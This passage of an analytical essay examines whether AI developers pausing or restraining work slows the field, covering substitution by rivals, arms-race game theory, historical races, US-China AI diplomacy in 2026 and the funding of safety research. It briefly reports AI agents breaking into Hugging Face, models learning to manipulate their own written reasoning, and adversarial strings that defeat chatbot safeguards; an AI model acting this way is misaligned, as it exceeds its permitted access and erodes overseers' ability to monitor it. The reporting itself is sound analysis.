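| All its staff and computers go to rivals | 100% | None | None |
| Rivals feel less pressure and cut their own effort by a tenth | 67.5% | 18% | 5.2 months |

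Nobody has established that the square root is the right rule for AI. Losing a quarter of the effort would slow the field by 25 per cent if progress were proportional to effort, and by less than 13 per cent if returns diminished faster than the square root implies.

Staff who leave a developer that has stopped may join its rivals, particularly if few other jobs use their skills. Its computers may also go to rivals. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic gave up those computers, the market formula would work in reverse, with the price of computing falling and other buyers taking more. The supply of existing chips cannot shrink in the short run, so the supply elasticity is close to zero and other buyers would take nearly everything Anthropic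 gave up. A developer that wants to slow the field therefore does better to keep its staff and computers and use them for safety work.

Papers a company has already published help its rivals catch up after it stops. But the company also stops publishing new ones, and if its rivals had relied on its ideas, the field slows by more than the company's share of the effort.

Competitive pressure is the hardest influence to predict. Rivals may hurry because a strong competitor is close behind, and relax when it leaves. But they may also see its departure as a chance to win its customers and raise more money. If a leading company speeds up the whole field, as Amodei concedes, its departure could slow progress by more than the loss of its own work.

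Holding back a finished model is a simpler case. The delay is the time the company withholds the model or the time its nearest rival needs to match it, whichever is shorter. If the rival needs two months, withholding the model for a year causes a two-month delay, and withholding it for six weeks causes a six-week delay.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Amodei wrote in his November essay that six weeks is a lot in this race, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). By his estimate, only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and China seldom trails them by more than six to twelve months. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the competing companies, and Anthropic gains if policymakers believe that the race is close but that America still has a lead to protect.

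Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A skilled user can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. So if Marlow had the best hacking model and kept it private, hospitals might have about half a year before criminals could download something as good, without the controls that Marlow could have put on its own service.

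Half a year is enough time to repair many computer systems, but far too short for the fifteen years of preparation in the earlier example. However, withholding a model may delay other developers by more than six to seven months. Epoch AI measured that gap while the leaders were releasing models, and other developers can study a released model, train on its answers and copy its methods. They can do much less of this with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

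Rivals also need money to take over abandoned work. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This makes them less likely to quickly replace all of a leading American developer's work, although the Chinese government could pay for more of it.

### Contracts that another company took

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on it, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract, which ran until 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

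By the end of 2019 journalists were reporting that Palantir, a data company with a large defence business, had taken over Google's work on Maven. The programme later grew far beyond Google's contract, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a version of the system. American forces have used Maven to help find targets for air strikes. Palantir had no rule like Google's against working on weapons, so it took on the work with fewer limits. Google's departure may have delayed the programme by some months, but did not stop it. The effect on Google lasted longer, as the company kept its promise about weapons in its principles until February 2025.

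In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms for military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

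OpenAI replaced the contract almost at once, but replacing the software took longer. Claude was already running on classified networks, and the government allowed six months to phase it out. The safeguards are harder to compare. OpenAI said its agreement respected the same two limits, but it accepted the "lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused and relied partly on existing law to enforce them. After critics objected, it added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal may have contributed to that addition by drawing attention to the subject. If so, the military accepted slightly stricter terms than it otherwise would have, though looser ones than Anthropic had wanted.

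The market formula helps explain why other companies replaced so much in both cases. The buyer was a government with a vast budget that was determined to have the technology, so d was close to zero. Several companies could do the work and wanted it, so s was high. The withdrawing company in each case controlled nothing that the others could not supply within a year or two. These cases are strong evidence for the replacement claim where a determined customer can choose among several willing suppliers, but weaker evidence where a company declines to invent something nobody else yet knows how to make.

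### Models that developers held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. It wanted to do more safety testing and feared starting a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within ten weeks Google and Microsoft had both announced chatbots of their own. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

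On the simplest reading, a rival filled the gap in three or four months, and the race began anyway. ChatGPT was not clearly much less careful than Claude would have been, since OpenAI had trained it to refuse some harmful requests, though users quickly found ways around this. Anthropic probably gave up a large commercial advantage. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had many times sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission.

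However, OpenAI had its own model and its own reasons for releasing ChatGPT, and it was not responding to Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Journalists later reported that one of those reasons was a fear that competitors, including Anthropic, were about to release a chatbot first. If that is right, Anthropic's restraint failed to remove the competitive pressure, because OpenAI knew that a rival chatbot existed but not that Anthropic was in no hurry to release it. Restraint that rivals don't know about can leave them as anxious as they would have been without it. At most, Anthropic delayed the industry's rush by the three or four months, and only if a chatbot from a little-known start-up would have set off the same rush.

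OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 had less visible results. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the company paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, on 3 September, and five days later it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Because OpenAI kept producing new models, the pause left no obvious gap for a rival to fill. It may have made the paused work safer, but it provides almost no evidence about the substitution rate.

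On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further and became the first frontier developer to follow the September calls for a slowdown with a delay of its own. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November until January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. More than 100 technical staff were moving from capabilities research to safety and security work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that the delay applies only to this model's pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's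 research.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

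How far the 14-day wait sets a developer back depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If researchers work 20 per cent faster with the new model, the wait sets them back by between two and three days. If the model doubles their speed, they lose a week. Either delay is small enough that a rival would gain little by exploiting it, but the delay will grow as AI does more of the research. With a model that doubled researchers' speed, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set a developer back by a month or more.

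The training delay is larger, though faster training may make up part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, or about 17 per cent every six weeks. If its computing power grew at the same rate and all of it went into training, a run planned to last three months would take nearly two weeks less if it started six weeks late, so it would finish a little over four weeks late.

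By early December it was too soon to know whether anyone would fill this gap. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether other companies would slow down too, and none had announced a matching delay. The substitution rate should stay low because Anthropic is keeping the staff it moves, so rivals cannot hire them, and because it announced the delay publicly, so rivals know they have less reason to hurry. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss of business either. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

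But six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between American developers, so even if no rival catches up, the delay will be weak evidence that a company could safely stop for six months. Measuring the substitution rate requires knowing whether competitors moved their training runs forward in response, and companies seldom publish those schedules. The outside evaluators now starting work inside Anthropic and OpenAI might find out, if the companies let them see the schedules and report any changes.

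## Can predicting a race bring it about?

How other companies respond to Anthropic's delay will depend partly on what they expect of one another. A developer that expects its rivals to slow down can do the same with less risk of falling behind, but one that expects them to use the delay to get ahead has a reason to hurry. "Someone else will build it" is a prediction about those rivals, and they can hear it. If they speed up because they believe it, the prediction is self-fulfilling.

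### Merton's bank

Merton (1948) named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 and a rumour that it could not pay its debts. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, it failed within days. The rumour was false when it started and came true only because people believed it.

Merton thought wars could start in the same way. If two countries believe war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

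Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts from a false belief. He warned that people who make such predictions will later cite the outcome as proof that they were right all along. If someone predicted an AI race in 2015, founded a laboratory to compete in it and now cites the race as proof, they have not shown that the prediction was correct when they made it. A prediction can also help prevent the event it describes, which is what people who warn of an AI disaster hope their warnings will do.

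Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, rising to 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash. After the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average for the next twelve years was 28. Depositors no longer had to judge whether a rumour was true, because they would get their money back either way.

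### Two games

Whether beliefs can affect an AI race this much depends on what the racers stand to gain. Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Predictions make no difference in this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would race even if it were sure that the other would not.

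Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs to argue that racing is not in any country's interest. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they think a country may need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, and rivals who fall behind can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

That cut is too small to support their conclusion. With the payoff for racing alone at 3, a country does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and one point better if its rival races. So it should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss at length the danger that a country building superintelligence in a hurry could lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.

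| Your country's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when the winner also bears the danger | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p > 1 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will restrain if it is sure enough that the other will.

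In this game a prediction can decide the outcome. Suppose each country thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, so both hold back. Then a minister in one country announces that the other is bound to race, and the minister's country lowers its estimate to 40 per cent. It starts racing, its rival notices and races too, and the minister appears to have been right.

The threshold of one half depends on the numbers in the example. The general formula is a/(a + b), where a is what a country loses by restraining when its rival races, and b is what it loses by racing when its rival restrains. Both are 1 in the table. If a race were so dangerous that it was worth only 0.5 to each country, a would fall to 0.5 and the threshold to one third. With Carlsmith's invented extinction risks, a country that cared only about survival should restrain if it thought its rival had more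 than a one in five chance of restraining.

An arrangement like deposit insurance would work by reducing a. If inspectors could detect a secret project early enough for the other country to catch up, the payoff from holding back alone might be 0.75 instead of 0. Each country would then need only 20 per cent confidence that the other would hold back, so inspectors would not have to convince either one that its rival was trustworthy.

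Real governments don't know their payoffs, and two leaders may see them differently. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless of what anyone predicts. Which of the two games people see therefore depends as much on their view of AI risk as on their view of China.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed a race and modelled how much safety the racers would give up. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

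A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. What it thinks of a rival's success depends on its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing on its own. With a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

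| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

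The model also suggests how a false prediction could do harm in an existing race. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If somebody persuaded it that its lead was only 0.2, it would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent.

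But the teams in this model cannot stop, sign an agreement or check on one another, so its result about information is a poor argument against outside evaluators. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, whereas evaluators could report how careful each company is. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

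### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and many scientists later joined the American bomb project because they feared that Hitler would have a bomb first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. His armaments minister and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The American army took charge of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, that summer.

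The Allies learned only late in the war how far Germany was from an atomic bomb. An American intelligence unit called the Alsos mission followed the armies across Europe, looking for German scientists and their papers. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The following April, in a cave at Haigerloch, the mission found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

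Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, left in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Hardly anyone else left. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He also recalled that Leslie Groves, the general in charge, said at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

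The Bulletin's article argues that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. This seems correct, since even a small chance of Hitler having the only atomic bombs was worth a great effort to guard against. It is harder to defend continuing the project for other reasons after the original one disappeared in late 1944. The project's leaders had never said what evidence about Germany would lead them to stop.

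The United States raced to build an atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and in doing so helped start a Soviet bomb project. Germany was not competing, and its leaders knew too little about the American project to react to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on splitting the atom, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Soviet spies later supplied details of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of it in 1949.

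### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use during 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians and strategists warned of a "missile gap" that would leave America open to blackmail or a surprise attack, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear weapons, as saying that a new estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

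Both Soviet and American claims contributed to the false forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would receive most of the new American missiles, produced some of the highest estimates, and officials ignored the lower ones from the Army and the Navy. Forecasts about AI may be even more prone to this kind of mistake. The Bulletin's article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake advances in AI and frighten others into trying to copy abilities that nobody has.

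Kennedy's government learned that the gap favoured America but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built missiles rapidly after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. So something like the forecast of 1958 came true several years late, after an American build-up that the forecast had helped to justify. This case is closer than the German bomb to Merton's example of the two countries. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want parity, and they might have built as many missiles even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a gap.

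### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip company Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for the next ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The industry roughly kept to that schedule for decades, and Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Moore's law became a self-fulfilling prediction through planning. From the early 1990s, American chip companies published a joint roadmap listing what each step of manufacturing would have to achieve, and by what year, for the doubling to continue. Asian and European companies joined at the end of the decade. A firm that made lenses for chip factories could now expect a dozen other suppliers to deliver on time, so it could invest in equipment that would be useless otherwise. Chip makers also assumed that their competitors would keep to the schedule,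 and feared being late.

However, a prediction can help people coordinate to achieve something only if it is physically possible. Around 2000, Intel expected to make processors that ran at ten gigahertz within about a decade. Speeds levelled off at less than half of that because the chips became too hot, although the whole industry had wanted and planned for faster ones.

The roadmap also shows that fierce competitors can follow a shared timetable. A 1984 American law helped by reducing the antitrust risk of joint research. AI developers could in principle use a shared timetable to go more slowly, but it would be harder to keep to. No chip company gained by falling behind the roadmap, whereas an AI company might gain a great deal by secretly running ahead of the timetable.

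### Laboratories founded to beat one another

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2015 Altman proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI, so that Google would not develop advanced AI first. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to focus more on safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose founders promised not to release any product before a safe superintelligence.

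These founders all expected someone to build very powerful AI, and thought it would be better if they did it themselves. Each may have been right about their own laboratory, but every new laboratory also gave the existing ones another competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five at the highest enmity raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. The risk rises from 67 to 83 per cent if teams know only their own capabilities or know everyone's.

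Google's behaviour is some evidence that this pressure was real. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, but the company offered the public a rival to ChatGPT only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI was founded to stop Google from winning, yet it seems to have made Google move faster. However, OpenAI's founders had other motives too, including scientific ambition and money, and many of the same researchers would have worked on AI somewhere even if nobody had feared Google.

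### Talk about China

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country that leads in AI will rule the world. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, reports that this view soon became common in the world's capitals, and argues that the story of an "AI arms race" creates its own dangers. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of being in one. Talking about a race can encourage people to neglect safety, or make conflict between countries more likely, even if nobody has started to race.

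Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay opposing AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. Companies that gain from belief in a race may still be right about it, but the missile gap is a reason to check their estimates against those of people who gain nothing.

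Ó hÉigeartaigh examined whether China was racing towards AGI and concluded that neither its public statements nor the available evidence about its investment showed that it was. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited this conclusion in 2025 and added that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. They argued that if China was not racing, an American decision to race might persuade it to start, both by frightening it and by convincing it that mutual restraint was impossible.

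This evidence is about a year and a half old, and it was always stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, but the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. China can want wealth and power from AI without racing to build superintelligence first, though an American official may find it hard to tell the two apart.

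### The case that competition came first

A Chinese company was competing with American ones for AI researchers years before politicians began to speak of a race. In December 2012 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their new company. The Chinese company Baidu bid against Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, and Google won with $44 million. In 2017 China's government set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in what companies and governments were doing.

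Dafoe's account of military and economic competition explains why states might race even if nobody told them to. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge similarly argued in 1993 that people had so much to gain from superintelligent machines that they would do anything to build them first. If Vinge was right, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, and discouraging people from talking about races would achieve nothing.

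The evidence fits this argument better for companies than for governments. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and would do so even if nobody called it a race. Predictions probably did not create this competition, but they have raised its apparent stakes. A company can compete for customers without believing that the first to build superintelligence will control the world. That belief rests on a forecast about a technology that does not exist yet, and it is what makes cutting safety work to save three months seem reasonable.

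### Autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to join eventually in slowing AI, but he also asked the American government to deny China advanced chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. An American effort to get further ahead looks the same to a Chinese official whether the motive is safety or victory. In an assurance game, that effort lowers China's confidence that America will restrain itself.

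The American government's signals were also inconsistent. Bessent had said that America could not pause because China would not, yet on 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, he announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Sedensky (2026) notes in *Bessent* that President Donald Trump had been resisting calls to slow down, arguing that this would help China catch up. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, on the day of his summit with President Xi Jinping, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

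At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count as serious. The White House said that the governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. Two days later, The Express Tribune reported China's view of the talks under the headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

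Trump ruled out going further. On 26 September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Three days later he said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

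Trump's reason is odd because the usual argument for racing is that a rival is close behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be most careful when it knows it is far ahead. For the same reason, Amodei wanted America to use its lead to work on safety. If America must race whether China is close or far behind, the size of its lead has no bearing on the decision. Trump's other remarks suggest a simpler explanation, which is that he doesn't believe in the danger and so still values racing alone at 4.

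On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

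The accord might help American companies trust one another a little more if the evaluators publish what they find. But it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may go. A developer that suspects a rival of cheating would still lose as much by holding back alone as before, so the accord lacks the feature that made deposit insurance work.

In November, Bessent described the dialogue with China in similarly modest terms. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow down. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Americans should "harbour no illusions" about their differences with China. Shared tests would still be useful, because two governments cannot agree on a limit to dangerous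 abilities until they can measure those abilities in the same way.

Meanwhile, the Chinese company Moonshot had held back a capability without an agreement. It released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which made the model worse at hacking. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. A skilled user who has the weights can undo a model's refusal training, so leaving the material out was a more durable safeguard.

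The sacrifice may have been small, since it affected one kind of skill and anyone who downloads the model can try to train that skill back in. One company's decision is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. But it counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will never give up performance for safety unless their rivals do too, and an American developer who uses that assumption to justify hurrying should revise it.

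## Does AI safety work depend on commercial revenue?

When Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work in November 2026, it could pay them because companies buy Claude and investors expect many more to do so. Developers who make the commercial-necessity claim often point to facts like this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models.
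2. Those models cost billions of dollars to build.
3. Only investors and customers will provide that much money.
4. A company at the frontier can also influence its rivals and the law.

They conclude that people who care about safety should build frontier models and sell them.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known defence of the first step. The company thought AI might have as large an impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and was not confident that it would go well. It argued that some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly. Anthropic admitted that working at the frontier could speed up a dangerous technology, but feared that researchers who always used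 outdated models would miss the problems that mattered. The essay says little about money, but *Claude's Constitution* later described commercial success as central to the company's mission.

### OpenAI and its donors

The best evidence for the argument's steps about money comes from OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought so small a sum would make them look hopeless, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year.

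The emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) show how soon OpenAI expected to need the money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand its stock of AI chips from 600 to 5,000. He estimated this would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Donors could have paid both amounts. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years. Its leaders therefore changed the nonprofit's structure because they expected it to fall behind Google, not because it was about to collapse.

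They were right about the cost of keeping up. Sutskever thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware in total, and Anthropic now spends nearly that much on computing and infrastructure every three months. They were probably also right about donors. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had convinced about AGI showed some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years, nearly a hundred times what the nonprofit had raised in donations.

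OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it published them while Musk was suing it. But Musk had agreed that OpenAI needed far more money. In December 2018 he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would be too little and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The founders also had personal reasons to prefer a company. During the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

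However, OpenAI wanted the billions to build AGI. Sutskever's list of what it needed included the best AI results each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A group that wanted only to study safety could have managed with much less. One of the most widely used safety methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was developed with small models, partly by OpenAI when it was still a nonprofit. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. Developers later used the method to train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

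### What the Musk trial decided

Musk's lawsuit might have tested whether OpenAI was entitled to change its structure. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and direct $150 billion to charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims.

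The jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether the founders had broken it. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer promised to appeal. Even a ruling on those questions might not have shown whether OpenAI needed investors, because a charity can break its promises for sound financial reasons or change lawfully without needing to.

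### Which research needs the newest models?

Some safety research needs only models that anyone can download. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found strings of apparently meaningless characters that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although the researchers had no access to the inner workings of either. Theoretical work and much of the work on how governments could verify an agreement need no frontier model.

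Other research starts with small models and later needs large ones. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers found a way to pick out individual concepts inside a tiny language model, but they could not tell whether the method would work on a commercial model until they tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet the following year. It worked, and the many internal patterns they found included some associated with deception and dangerous code.

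The argument that safety researchers need frontier models is strongest for problems that appear first in those models. Pachocki, for example, reported that OpenAI's models were getting better at manipulating their own written reasoning. Researchers with only older models could have guessed this but not observed it.

But researchers can use a frontier model without building one, as outside evaluators of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do. They can also wait for open-weight models. If these are six or seven months behind the best closed models, as Epoch AI found for cyber tasks, outsiders can study many of the same behaviours about half a year later. The drawbacks are the delay and that outsiders can rarely experiment with how a frontier developer trains its models. These are reasons to want safety researchers inside the companies that build frontier models, but weaker reasons to found another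 such company.

Safety researchers' need for the newest models also depends on how fast developers build them. A danger that first appears in next year's model is urgent because somebody will build that model. If all developers waited a year, researchers could spend that year studying existing models without missing anything in newer ones. The first step of the argument is therefore much stronger for a company whose rivals are racing than for an industry deciding whether to slow down.

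### How much of the effort goes to safety?

Even if safety research needs revenue, a developer may spend very little of its revenue on safety. Outsiders have tried to estimate the share from what the companies publish. One analysis used a Google language model to estimate the probability that each title concerned safety, for 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. It counted a title as safety work if the model rated this more likely than not, and fitted a curve for each company.

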